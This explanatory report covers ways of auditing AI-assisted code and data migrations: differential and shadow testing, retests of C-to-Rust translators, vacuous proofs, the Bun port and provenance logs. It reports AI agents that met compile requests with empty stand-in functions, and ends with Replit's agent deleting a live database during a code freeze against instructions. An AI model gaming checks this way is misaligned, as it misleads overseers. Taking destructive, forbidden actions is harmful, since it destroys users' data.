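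Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries*, translate programs from Go to Rust. The two languages may store the same thing, such as an encryption key, in different ways, so a model writes adapters that convert values between them. The system checks that values are unchanged after conversion from Go to Rust and back, then runs both versions of each function on the project's test inputs. If the outputs differ, the model rewrites the function and tries again.

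The average success rate across six projects was 95.83%, but success means that the old and new versions agreed on the inputs that guided the repairs. Errors in the adapters can also cancel each other out, as in any round trip.

### Differences that are not errors

Two versions can disagree even though both are correct. The C standard leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as shifting a number by more bits than it has, so a compiler may produce any result. When McKeeman's system found a difference, it reran the program with each arithmetic operation replaced by a function that checked for violations of the standard, and discarded the test if there were any. Similarly, a birth date of 00/00/0000 in a database has no correct conversion unless the instructions provide one.

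Rounding also causes harmless differences, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. McKeeman's test programs printed only a few significant digits. Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026), in *Kaizen*, a system for testing translated scientific programs, offer three measures of the gap between outputs *x* and *y*:

- the sum of the absolute differences, Σ|*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*|
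- the square root of the summed squares, √Σ(*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²
- the largest single difference, max|*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*|

A tester can limit either the sum of the differences between the old and new outputs or the largest single difference, and the choice affects which errors the test catches. Suppose a program outputs a million values, each with a harmless rounding difference of up to 0.000000001. These differences can add up to 0.001, so a limit on the sum has to allow at least that much, and one value that is wrong by 0.0005 may pass. A limit on the largest single difference would catch it.

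When output is random, a tester who controls both programs can sometimes give them the same random numbers. If not, the tester can measure the noise. Twitter's tool *Diffy* sends every request to one copy of the new version and two copies of the old. According to its documentation, differences between the two old copies can only be noise. If a field differs about as often between the old copies as between old and new, the new code is probably not the cause. However, a real error in a very noisy field is hard to see with this method.

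Some differences are intended, like the fresher usage data at Temporal. An auditor who accepts such a difference should describe it narrowly, for example "the new total includes today's rows", and keep checking the column for other differences.

Developers can avoid most intended differences by translating first and improving later. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes using coding agents to port part of the Ladybird web browser from C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The new code had to produce exactly the same bytes as the old, so any difference was a fault. To match, it even copies how the old code stores temporary values. Kling admits that the result is not good Rust and plans to tidy it up after the old version is gone.

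The remaining differences need sorting. McKeeman's system separated crashes, endless loops and wrong outputs, then kept shortening each test program as long as the problem persisted. Programs of 500 to 600 lines typically shrank to a few lines, often after 10,000 or more compilations. The same bug kept reappearing until someone fixed it, so people had to discard duplicates. In a migration, grouping differences by field, source and type of change similarly sorts them and collects duplicates, so the 3,000 wrong birth dates would form one group with one cause.

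### Running both systems on live traffic

Generated inputs can miss what real users do. In shadow testing, the new system receives a copy of the live traffic while users still get their answers from the old one (Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* briefly describes this). The new system must not act on what it receives, or a customer's payment might go out twice.

Kling ran the old and new code together while browsing the web and compared their output for every piece of JavaScript on the pages. Ladybird (2026) kept this comparison as a setting that any developer can turn on.

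AWS used shadow testing on a much larger scale to replace its authorization engine, which decides more than a billion times a second whether to allow a request. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes the four-year project. The team wrote a formal specification of the old engine's behaviour and proved that the new code followed it. During 2023 they ran the new engine alongside the old one, first on 0.1% of requests and eventually on all of them.

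The shadow tests exposed seven mismatches. The proofs were sound in every case, but the specification had left out some of the old engine's behaviour. For example, the team had believed nobody needed milliseconds in dates and dropped them to simplify the proofs, but this occasionally changed a decision. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10^15 requests. AWS then switched over, kept the old engine running as the shadow for another month, found no differences and turned it off.

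Even after 10^15 matching requests, rare mismatches are still possible. If those requests were a random sample of future requests, the rule of three would put the mismatch rate at no more than 3 in 10^15. At a billion requests a second, that still allows about one mismatch every four days. But live traffic isn't a random sample of future requests. A bank that runs both systems in parallel throughout May will not learn whether the new one prepares year-end tax statements correctly.

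### Eleven C-to-Rust translators tested again

Many research systems use language models to translate C into Rust, which prevents most of the memory errors that C allows. Each system checks its own translations and reports the share that pass. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined how far those checks can be trusted.

Hassnain surveyed 34 systems. Only one had tested its check on translations known to be wrong. In 25 systems, the model used test inputs to revise its work, but only six of those 25 reported results on held-out inputs. Hassnain retested all eleven systems that had released both the original C and their Rust translations in runnable form.

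Fixed scripts generated nearly all the inputs, including extreme values, empty files and unusual combinations of options. Hassnain ran both versions and compared every output, including return values, printed text, exit codes and written files. A difference counted only if the C program met three conditions on that input:

- Tools that detect memory errors and undefined operations reported nothing, with either of two compilers.
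- The program gave the same results at three levels of compiler optimisation, which can reveal reads of uninitialised memory that those tools miss.
- The program gave the same results whether the compiler treated characters as signed or unsigned numbers.

Hassnain then read the Rust code to find the cause of each difference and counted all differences with the same cause as one defect. Of 180 candidates, 160 remained. Most of the 20 exclusions involved undefined behaviour, inputs that the original program's documentation rules out, or values that the C standard does not fix.

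All eleven systems had released defective translations. The 160 defects were in 126 translations. Of these defects, 93 caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs, and another 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. In 12 cases, the Rust code followed a bug fix or a recorded expected answer instead of the C code, and some users might prefer the Rust behavior.

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations, including 56 with an error on ordinary inputs. For 81 of the 86, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. One of the errors was in a function that VERT, one of the eleven systems, had translated. The function should return the *n*th hexagonal number, and the C version is a single formula:

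```c
int hexagonal(int n) {
    return n * (2 * n - 1);
}
```

The Rust version, slightly simplified here, adds up a series:

```rust
fn hexagonal(n: i32) -> i32 {
    let mut total = 0;
    for i in 1..=n {
        total += 2 * i - 1;
    }
    total
}
```

The series adds up to *n*², so for *n* = 3 the Rust returns 9 and the C returns 15. The two agree when *n* is 0 or 1. A reviewer who hadn't seen the C would have little reason to question the Rust, but one comparison at *n* = 2 would have exposed the error.

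A large number of tests doesn't help if none of them covers the faulty case. Syzygy translated a file compressor from C to Rust, and its paper reports that the translation passed tests on a million random inputs of at least 10 characters. But given an empty file, the Rust version writes nothing, while the C version writes a valid empty archive.

In three other cases, the check did run an input that could expose the error, but it compared only part of the result. In a poker program translated by SACTOR, one function returned "true" for every card. The program's own test printed a failure but ended with the exit code for success, and SACTOR checked only the exit code. RustMap's version of the compressor bzip2 put 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file. RustMap's check recovered the data with a recovery tool before comparing it, so it passed files that the normal program rejects.

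Checks that compared full outputs did reject bad translations. ACTOR's recorded inputs exposed defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected. FLOURINE's check rejected all six of its defective files, but FLOURINE released them as successes anyway, apparently after mixing up early attempts with accepted ones. An audit should therefore confirm that the files in use are the ones that passed.

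To test the comparison itself, Hassnain also planted bugs one at a time in working translations and counted how many it caught. The table covers the eight systems with a reported share of bugs caught.

| System | Translations tested | With a defect | Defective but accepted by the system's own check | Planted bugs the re-test caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 functions | 48 | 48 | At least 78% (integer functions) or 60% (others) |
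| FLOURINE | 286 functions | 6 | 0 | 88% (number functions only) |
| ACTOR | 149 programs and libraries | 36 | 26 | At least 42% |
| AdaTrans | 100 short programs | 9 | 1 | At least 75% |
| SACTOR | 34 translations | 5 | 5 | At most 63% |
| His2Trans | 8 libraries | 2 | 2 | 53% |
| C2SaferRust | 4 command-line tools | 3 | 3 | 20% |
| PtrTrans | 1 library | 1 | No record | 91% |

The 20% for C2SaferRust is low mainly because the generated inputs never reached much of the code. Hassnain found no defect in one of the four tools, but a comparison that misses four out of five planted bugs can't show that the tool is correct. The 160 defects are therefore probably an undercount.

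The shares of defective translations are less informative about current AI, because some of these systems used old models, such as Claude 2 in VERT's case, and the released files were not always the ones behind a paper's main results. More than half of ACTOR's wrongly accepted translations differed from the original C code only in how they read unusual numbers, such as 3.14 where the program expects a whole number. The evidence about the checks is stronger, because a check that never runs the input that exposes a defect would miss it whichever model wrote the code.

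### Scientific code that passes its developers' tests

Ludwig and colleagues found the same weakness in scientific software. They tested translations of 16 programs from CUDA, which runs on NVIDIA's graphics chips, to OpenMP, which runs on a wider range of hardware. Three small models trained for this kind of work produced the translations.

Before translation, Kaizen makes harmless changes to each program, such as renaming variables or adding code that never runs. This yields many versions that should behave alike, and makes it harder for a model to succeed by repeating a translation it has memorized. Kaizen then runs each translation that compiles on generated inputs. It counts a translation as correct only if it passes on every input, usually according to the program's own accuracy check.

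In one case, a model translated a program that simulates nerve cells. After a cell fires, it has to wait before it can fire again. Kaizen had added two unused variables just before the line that counts down the waiting time. The model removed the variables, which was reasonable, but it also removed the countdown.

The faulty translation compiled and passed three of the developers' test inputs, the largest of which simulated 500,000 cells for 50 steps. It failed on a generated input with only 1,280 cells and a single step. The outputs differed by about 0.001, which was the program's tolerance, so a slightly looser tolerance might have hidden the fault.

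The table gives results for the largest of the three models, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Program | Versions that compiled | Versions correct on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Vector products (cross) | 100% | 100% |
| Adding embedding vectors (dense-embedding) | 98% | 100% |
| Interpolating map data (aidw) | 99% | 47% |
| Nerve cells (lif) | 100% | 0% |
| Reversing an array (flip) | 99% | 0% |
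| Fast image filtering (winograd) | 94% | 0% |

Whether code compiled barely predicted whether it was correct. The developers' inputs exposed none of the remaining errors, which Ludwig and colleagues sorted into six types, including dropped statements, loops that stop too early and two-dimensional positions collapsed into one dimension.

Some of the disagreement behind the zeros may come from bugs in the original programs, because on a few generated inputs for the nerve-cell program and two others, the original failed its own check and the translation passed. The models are also far weaker than the agents companies now use for migrations, so the failure rates probably don't apply to those agents.

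### Proving that two versions agree

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, while a proof of equivalence covers every input within a stated range. Proving that a language model always translates correctly would be extremely hard. Translation validation avoids this by proving that each individual translation matches its source.

One common technique is symbolic execution. A tool runs each program with a symbol such as *n* in place of a number and builds a formula for the output. A program called a solver then searches for a value that makes the two formulas differ. For the hexagonal numbers, it would find a value such as *n* = 2, where *n*(2*n* − 1) differs from *n*². If no such value exists, the programs give the same output for every input that the formulas cover.

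Loops make this harder because the tool may be unable to determine how many times a loop will run. Bounded model checking follows each loop up to a fixed number of repetitions and checks nothing beyond that. With a limit of ten, it will miss a difference that appears only on the eleventh repetition.

*VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) checks a model's Rust translation of a program at three levels. A conventional, rule-based converter first produces a reference version in reliable but almost unreadable Rust. The system compares the model's translation with this reference on random inputs, then with bounded model checking, which covers loops only up to a set limit, and finally with a full check that also proves no loop can run beyond that limit. The paper reports that, with Claude 2 as the translator, 54% of 1,394 programs passed the random tests and 42% passed the bounded check.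 Only 43 programs passed the full check within two minutes. Even the full check covers only lists no longer than the one in an example.

Query-equivalence checkers apply the same idea to databases. They search for a set of tables on which the old and new queries would return different rows. No method can decide equivalence for every pair of queries, so the checkers limit the kinds of query they handle or the number of rows they check. They can also miss differences because of their assumptions. For example, a checker that assumes integers can be arbitrarily large would have missed the overflow in Temporal's query.

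*Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs to translate small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. For each program, a solver searches for any input on which the old and new versions would return different values, store different data or send out different records. Heimdall proved 109 of 115 translations equivalent.

When the solver finds a difference, the translation may be wrong or it may have fixed a bug in the original. A language model classifies each difference, sending faulty translations back for repair and reporting suspected bugs in the original to a person. This process exposed nine bugs in real programs, two of which leaked secret memory addresses. The programs' developers have fixed eight of the nine.

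But a translation that faithfully copies an old bug still passes. In a test with 16 programs containing deliberate bugs, Heimdall missed three. In one of the three, the original program published a whole 32-byte record, although only the first 16 bytes were meant to be public. The translation did the same, so the proof was correct and the leak remained. Under the definitions used for the bank, this is an inherited defect. A proof of equivalence can't find such a defect by itself, because it treats the old program's behavior as correct.

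### Proofs that prove nothing

A model checker reports success if no run of the program violates a stated condition, even if no run ever reaches that condition. Logicians call a result of the latter kind vacuous. For example, "all the bank's branches on the Moon are profitable" is vacuously true because the bank has no branches there.

Hassnain found this problem in VERT's released files. The test program ran the Rust function on the fixed value 12 but gave the reference version either 0 or 1. In all 21 defective functions that had passed the bounded check, the model checker never reached the line that compared the results. The same was true of all 90 bounded passes in VERT's records, including those for correct translations.

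The faulty hexagonal function was one of the 21. Fixing the test program so that it reached the comparison would not have been enough here, because the two versions agree at 0 and 1, and a proof covering only those inputs would be valid but nearly useless.

VERT's random tests had a similar gap. The released command only replayed saved inputs, and just two of 506 test programs came with any. VERT's records don't show whether the original passes came from this command or from a search for new inputs. When Hassnain ran such a search for 30 seconds per function, it reported failures in 24 of 36 defective integer functions, but only six of those reports were true differences on valid inputs.

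An auditor can easily detect a vacuous proof by replacing the comparison with a condition that is always false, such as 1 = 2. If the checker still reports success, it isn't reaching that line. Giving the checker a translation that is known to be wrong tests more of the process. Heimdall was the only system in Hassnain's survey tested this way, and it caught all 119 altered programs. Its developers made each one by changing a single field in the compiled code and confirming that the program's behaviour changed.

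### A second converter for the bank's birth dates

In the bank example, fault B passed every invariant the bank applied. Differential testing can find it if the bank has another way of converting the dates. Suppose someone writes a second converter and the bank runs both on every birth date. Whether this exposes fault B depends on how the second converter reads dates from the closed branches, which wrote the month first.

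| How the second version reads dates from closed branches | 03/04/1961 (4 March) | 03/25/1961 (25 March) | What the bank learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month first | Results differ | Results agree | All 3,000 wrong dates stand out |
| Day first, with no alternative | Results agree on the wrong date | Second version fails | The failures point to the unusual format |
| Day first, switching to month first if the date is impossible | Results agree on the wrong date | Results agree | Nothing |

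The second converter in the middle row is cruder than the first, but it is more useful to the auditor than an exact copy would be because it fails in a different way. To get the result in the top row, the bank should have the second converter's author work from the closed branches' own paperwork rather than the first converter's code.

The old banking system can also serve as the second version. If it calculates customers' ages for pension offers, for example, the bank could compare those ages with the new system's. But if the old system reads the dates by the rule in the bottom row, both systems will calculate the same wrong ages and the comparison won't reveal the error.

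That agreement would hide damage. The old database still contains the text 03/04/1961, so anyone who learns how the branches wrote dates can recover the correct birthday, but the new database contains only 3 April. Once the bank deletes the old records, it can no longer correct the wrong birthdays by fixing the software.

If instead the new converter were right and the old system wrong, the comparison would show 3,000 differences, all of them improvements. An agent told to remove every difference would then corrupt 3,000 correct dates. Someone has to find out which version is right before anyone changes the code.

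Differential testing adds little for faults A and C, which the bank's invariants already caught. For fault A, it would be a poor substitute for the invariants. If a second model rewrote the notes, its wording would differ from the first model's in almost every note, and the 200 altered numbers would be lost among millions of harmless differences.

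## Relying on the existing test suite when a codebase is ported

A company that ports a program to another language can often check the new version with the tests its developers wrote for the old one, which include the expected results. The port of the JavaScript runtime Bun from Zig to Rust relied heavily on such tests, and Bun's developers and critics have argued publicly about how much the tests proved.

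### The port of Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, says the version written in Zig repeatedly crashed and leaked memory. Zig programmers must release memory themselves, whereas Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes this leads to.

The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the port at once. It took 11 days in May 2026 and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. The port added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same work. He asked for a translation that kept the old structure, so that almost any change in behaviour would be a mistake.

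Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the tests worked on both the original and the port. Simon Willison (2026) notes that they could therefore serve as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any version of a program should pass. At first, 972 test files failed. Agents cut that number to 23 in two days. On 14 May every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two kinds of processor.

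Sumner reports how many assertions, the individual comparisons inside tests, ran on three of the platforms: 1,386,826 on Linux (in 60,624 tests), 1,259,953 on macOS and 1,007,544 on Windows. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked by hand that the tests were really running. He then merged the new code into Bun's main codebase, though he didn't yet consider it ready for release.

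By 8 July, eight weeks later, the team knew of 19 regressions (things that worked in the old version but broke in the new one) and had fixed them all.

### Code that looks the same and behaves differently

Most of the regressions came from code that looks almost identical in the two languages but does different things. This example, slightly simplified, concerns hot reloading, which updates a running web page when a developer edits a file. The Zig version was:

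```zig
assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected);
```

The Rust version was:

```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

Both lines add a file to a list and check the position it receives. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always adds the file before checking the result. Rust's `debug_assert!` runs only in debug builds, the slower versions that developers use for testing. In release builds, which users run, the compiler removes the whole line, so the program never adds the file. This broke hot reloading in some projects that used React, a library for building web pages.

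A test on a debug build could not have exposed this fault, because the step still ran there. A test on a release build would have needed the right kind of project and the right sequence of edits. Nobody working on the Zig code had a reason to test whether the step ran in a release build, because in Zig it always did.

The second example prints a package name in the terminal. In Zig:

```zig
Output.pretty("<r>{f}<r>", .{hyperlink});
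```

And in Rust:

```rust
Output::pretty(format_args!("<r>{}<r>", hyperlink));
```

The marker `<r>` resets the text colour. Zig's compiler replaces the markers before the program inserts the link, but the Rust function looked for them after the link had been inserted. The link ended in a backslash, which the function misread as part of the marker that followed, so it printed the marker's "r" as a letter. A package called oxfmt appeared on screen as oxfmtr. The program didn't crash, so a test that checked only whether the command finished would have passed.

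Sumner describes two other regressions that made Bun crash. One came from a placeholder that an agent had left in the code, with a comment saying that a later phase would replace it. The placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. It also exposed an old mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code, where the program wrote one place past the end of a list. On macOS and Linux, the old version would have overwritten other memory without warning, while Rust stopped the program. By the definitions used for the bank, this mistake was an inherited defect.

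### The test suite as a specification

An agent told to make every test pass is using the tests as a specification, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought to write down. Earlier in the port, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which met the request as written. After he changed the reviewing agents' instructions, the stand-ins stopped appearing.

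A test suite can also require behavior that was only a limitation of the old version. One of Bun's tests gave it a file with 25,000 nested tables and expected an error, because the old version ran out of stack memory, a kind of working memory. The Rust version used less stack memory and could read the file, so the test failed even though the program had improved. Someone then had to change either the test or the program.

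*How Bun PR #30412 (claude/phase-a-port) ports Zig to Rust*, an analysis by the GitHub user michaellady (2026), lists a change that "recalibrated" such tests shortly before the merge. It argues that the suite was adjusted to fit the new version. But another change on the same list is titled "revert non-additive test changes", which suggests that the team was undoing edits to existing tests. AI agents produced much of the analysis, so its findings need checking. Still, "no tests skipped or deleted" doesn't mean that no test changed, so an auditor should compare the old and new test files as well as the results.

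The agents also used the tests to repair their work, so the final passing result did not come from held-out tests. michaellady found no differential testing of the Rust version against the Zig one.

The bank's old tests would have a similar gap. The old database stored birth dates as text and didn't need to distinguish the month from the day, so its developers had no reason to write a test for the closed branches. A new system could pass every old test and still contain all 3,000 wrong dates in fault B.

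### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, attacked the port the day after Sumner's account appeared. His argument in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) has three premises:

1. The case for shipping a million unreviewed lines is that the test suite will catch every error.
2. The old version had many bugs that the suite had not caught.
3. A suite that failed to catch the bugs in the Zig code will not catch all the bugs in the Rust code either.

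He concludes that passing the suite is not enough to justify shipping the new code.

Both men have an interest in the outcome. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the port, so his account also advertises the company's product. Kelley has reason to defend Zig against the suggestion that it caused Bun's bugs. Bun gave Zig's foundation $60,000 a year, but the payments stopped after the acquisition. Kelley is grateful for the money, but he had long thought Bun's code was poor and writes that he was glad to see the project leave Zig.

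The first premise overstates Sumner's position. He also relied on a written rulebook and on reviews by separate copies of Claude, and he expected some regressions. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), which openly favours the port, praises this procedure. "Mostly unread" is a fair description of the code, although Sumner writes that he read a lot of it side by side with the original. The port averaged about 92,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read, and michaellady reports that no human reviewer formally approved the change.

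The second premise is true by Sumner's own account. He lists more than a dozen crashes and leaks that the team fixed in the last release of the Zig version, and reports that the Rust version fixes 128 bugs still present in that release. He also says the team was already testing the Zig version around the clock with generated programs. Kelley disputes this, writing that the team had told Zig's developers it did no such testing.

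The reply to Kelley is that a port has to preserve behaviour, and a test suite can detect changes in behaviour even if it can't show that the old behaviour was correct. If a test passed on the old version and fails on the new one, something has changed. The 972 files that failed at first show that Bun's suite detected many changes.

The bugs left in the old code are also a biased sample for judging what the suite can catch. Suppose a suite catches 90% of mistakes, and developers make 1,000 mistakes over several years. They fix the 900 that the tests expose, leaving only the 100 that the suite misses. The suite would look useless if judged by those 100, but if agents made 1,000 similar mistakes in a port, it would again expose 900.

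This answers the strong form of Kelley's argument but not a weaker one. In the same example, 100 of the port's mistakes would also remain, in places the tests had never covered. Bun's 19 regressions are of this kind, since they all got past more than a million assertions. michaellady describes 23 more faults, which the agents found during the port by examining the compiled machine code. The new code had broken Rust's rules on sharing memory, so the compiler had removed steps the program needed. michaellady infers that the tests alone would not have exposed these faults.

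Bun's existing test suite was good evidence that the port had not broken commonly tested behaviour, but weak evidence about everything else. How weak depends on how reliably the suite catches translation mistakes, and nobody appears to have published that figure. Anthropic advises teams to run their tests on deliberately broken code before a port, to confirm that the tests fail. The number of broken versions Bun's suite caught would help settle the dispute more than its number of assertions, because a test that repeats one comparison 10,000 times adds 10,000 assertions to the total.

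### Why 19 is not an escape rate

The 19 regressions are a lower limit on the number of errors that got through. A regression is counted only after someone triggers, notices and reports it, and traces it to the port. When Sumner published the figure, the Rust version of Bun had no stable release yet, so most users had never run it.

The Rust version of Bun did have one large group of users, because Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had run on it since 17 June. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the program. Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed" the change. That is good evidence against frequent crashes, but Claude Code is a single application and uses only some of Bun's features. The hosting company Prisma also ran the Rust version in production, after testing that it fixed the failures Prisma had met in the old version. Those tests were unlikely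 to find new bugs.

An auditor can't calculate an escape rate for Bun, because nobody knows how many errors the agents made or how many got through, including those still undiscovered. The 19 regressions in a million lines work out to one per 53,000 lines, but that rate counts only the faults people had found by early July.

### Separating port regressions from other bugs

Later releases make the count harder to interpret. The first stable Rust version came out on 20 August, more than three months after the merge. Its release notes, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), list fixes for over 2,900 issues since version 1.3 and many new features. Willison said the notes played down the rewrite. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) listed fixes for another 202 issues, and *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) followed the next day.

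| Group of bugs | Number | Where they came from |
|---|---|---|
| Regressions that Sumner attributed to the port by 8 July | 19 | The port |
| Bugs fixed in the Rust version by 8 July and still present in the last Zig release | 128 | The old version |
| Issues fixed between 1.3 and 1.4 | Over 2,900 | Mixed, including fixes made before the port |
| Fixes in 1.4.1 labelled as regressions in 1.4.0 | 15 | The port or other changes made for 1.4 |
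| Regressions introduced in 1.4.1 and fixed in 1.4.2 | 2 | Work done after the port |

The 15 regressions in 1.4.0 are the most informative group. They are separate from the 19 that the team had fixed before the release. In one, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less stopped too early. In another, Bun wrote a compiled program to the wrong folder. The notes don't attribute any of the 15 to the port, and at least one probably has another cause. That bug affected how JavaScript converts a list that contains itself into text, which is handled by JavaScriptCore, a separate C++ engine that the port didn't replace. The known total from the port is therefore between 19 and 34, depending on how many of the 15 it caused.

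The total could be higher than 34, because most of the other fixes in 1.4.1 have no label. For instance, Bun had been storing some dates in MySQL databases with the wrong time whenever the connection's time zone was not UTC. Auditors worry most about silent errors like this one, and the notes don't show whether the Zig version had the same bug.

The number of proposed changes awaiting a decision is an even poorer guide. Lockwood (2026) counted 2,475 from Bun's own bot in late July in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, nearly twice as many as 18 days earlier. Piirainen put the total from all contributors above 5,000 in August in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. Both criticized how the project was going. The backlog shows that agents were proposing changes faster than the team could accept them, but a proposal may fix an old bug, add a feature or repeat another proposal.

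Bun's code is public, so anyone could check where each bug came from by running the steps that trigger it on the last version before the merge and the first version after it. A bug that appears in both predates the port, one that appears only in the second came from the port, and one that appears in neither came from later work. Doing this for a random sample of the fixes in 1.4 and 1.4.1 would give a much better estimate than the labels do, though it would still leave out errors that nobody has found.

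### Ports with other checks

Few codebases have a test suite as large as Bun's, or one that runs unchanged on the ported version. When Mike Krieger ported a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript, he had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results. Agents then fixed the differences until all seven matched. Anthropic also mentions a final comparison of every command's output.

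This is differential testing, so unlike Bun's suite it can cover output that no developer wrote a test for. But even if the seven scenarios had been a random sample of how people use the program, passing all of them would rule out only a failure rate above about 35%, and they had also guided the repairs. Krieger evidently didn't rely on them alone. Claude designed more tests, ran them four nights in a row and fixed what broke, finding small faults that the scenarios had missed.

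Google kept people more closely involved when it widened the ID numbers in its advertising code. Engineers could check the model's edits because each was a small change to code that otherwise stayed the same, whereas a port replaces every line.

Airbnb's engineers used language models to move about 3,500 test files from one testing library to another, so the tests that would normally check a migration were themselves being changed. A migrated test that passes may be correct, or it may have lost the comparison that used to make it fail when the program was wrong. Uber's migration of 600,000 tests carries the same risk. Auditors can find such weakened tests by deliberately adding faults to the program, running the old and new tests on it, and looking for faults that only the old tests catch.

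## Provenance records: tracing each output to its source

When an audit finds a wrong value, someone has to work out what caused it, which other values share the fault and what the correct values were. A provenance record helps with all three because it shows which source, rule, model and step produced each output. Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) warned in *Data Provenance* that people typically lose this information when they copy or transform a database.

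### Kinds of provenance

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether an output exists, and where-provenance is the place in the source that a value came from.

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, describe a travel website with one table of agencies and another of tours. A query lists the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. One agency, BayTours, appears in the result because it has a row in the first table and two boat tours in the second. Either tour would have been enough, so the why-provenance of the BayTours result row contains two alternatives, the agency's row with the first tour or the agency's row with the second. The where-provenance of its phone number is a single cell in the table of agencies.

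How-provenance also describes how the rows combined. It uses multiplication for rows the query needed together and addition for alternatives. If *a* is the agency's row and *b* and *c* are the tour rows, the how-provenance of BayTours is *ab* + *ac*.

Where-provenance, as Cheney and colleagues define it, requires the source and the output to hold the same value. The new balances in the bank's migration have it because they are copied from the old ones. Converted birth dates and rewritten notes do not, so their records must name the rule or prompt that changed them as well as the source.

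An auditor can't always work out provenance from the results alone, and sometimes has to know which query ran. Cheney and colleagues give an example of two queries that always return the same rows, although one copies the agency's name from the table of agencies and the other copies it from the table of tours.

### A standard model

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a general model for exchanging provenance between systems, published by the organisation that sets web standards. It has three basic types:

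- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an old customer record or the new version of it.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A conversion run is an activity.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

Relations link these types. At the bank, a conversion run used the old record and generated the new one, and the new record was derived from the old. The conversion program acted on behalf of an engineer, who keeps some responsibility for the result. The conversion rule is a plan, the model's term for a set of intended steps. A plan is also an entity, so it can have its own history, and the provenance record can show which version of the rule applied. Provenance statements can have provenance too, such as which program wrote the log.

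A process can use an input without deriving its output from it. In W3C's example, an artist mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas, so the painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. The distinction matters when a model receives ten customer notes in one request. The log can show that the model used all ten, but not whether a number in one rewritten note came from another note. Sending each note separately costs more but gives a clearer record.

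### What to record for one field

The table shows a useful record for one of the wrong dates in fault B.

| Item | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source value and location | 03/04/1961, with the old record's number and branch | To restore or reconvert the original |
| Rule or prompt, with its version | Birth-date rule, version 3 | To find other values with the same cause |
| Choice the rule made | Read day-first | To separate risky conversions from safe ones |
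| Model, with its version | None (a program converted the date) | To find changes that began with a new model |
| Time and run | Run 12, 02:14 | To find everything a faulty run produced |
| Output | 3 April 1961 | To show whether anyone has changed the value since |
| Later edits | None | To protect corrections that people have made |

Reviewers can rarely spot an error from the log alone. In this entry, the source is readable, the rule ran and the output is a valid date, so a reviewer would probably accept it.

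Fault C is an exception. If the log gives the source account of every balance, a program can list the balances that came from a different account, and all 40 will appear. This works only if the log records the row the program actually read, because a log of the row it was supposed to read would show nothing unusual.

### From one error to the rest

Suppose a customer of a closed branch complains that the bank has the wrong birthday. The log shows which rule converted the date, but the same rule converted millions of other dates correctly. Limiting the search to the closed branches leaves 60,000 records. Limiting it further to dates that are valid as either day-first or month-first, and that the rule treated as day-first, leaves about 3,270. These are the 3,000 wrong dates and roughly 270 dates such as 03/03/1961, which are correct in either order because the day and month are the same number.

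Reviewers could find the first of these dates only by luck or by specifically sampling the closed branches, but they can find the others with a single query.

The log is much less helpful for fault A. All the notes went through the same prompt and model, so tracing one altered note leads to 10 million others, nearly all of them correct. The log would help more if the errors had a narrower common cause, such as a new model version that processed only the last 50,000 notes.

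### Reversing a change

To fix the wrong dates, the bank needs the old text and has to know what has changed since the migration. Restoring a backup of the whole database would bring back the old dates, but it would erase every payment and change of address made since then. With a record for each field, the bank can correct the rule, rerun it on the affected dates and replace a date only if the current value still matches the migration's output. If the two differ, somebody has probably corrected the date already, and a person should decide which version to keep.

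No log makes every consequence of an error reversible. If the bank has sent pension offers based on the wrong ages, correcting the birth dates doesn't withdraw them, but the bank can use the list of affected records to see which customers to contact.

### What agents report about their own work

A record made by the system that carries out an operation is different from an agent's description of what the agent did. The description can be wrong, even when the agent appears to be admitting fault.

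In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's AI coding agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

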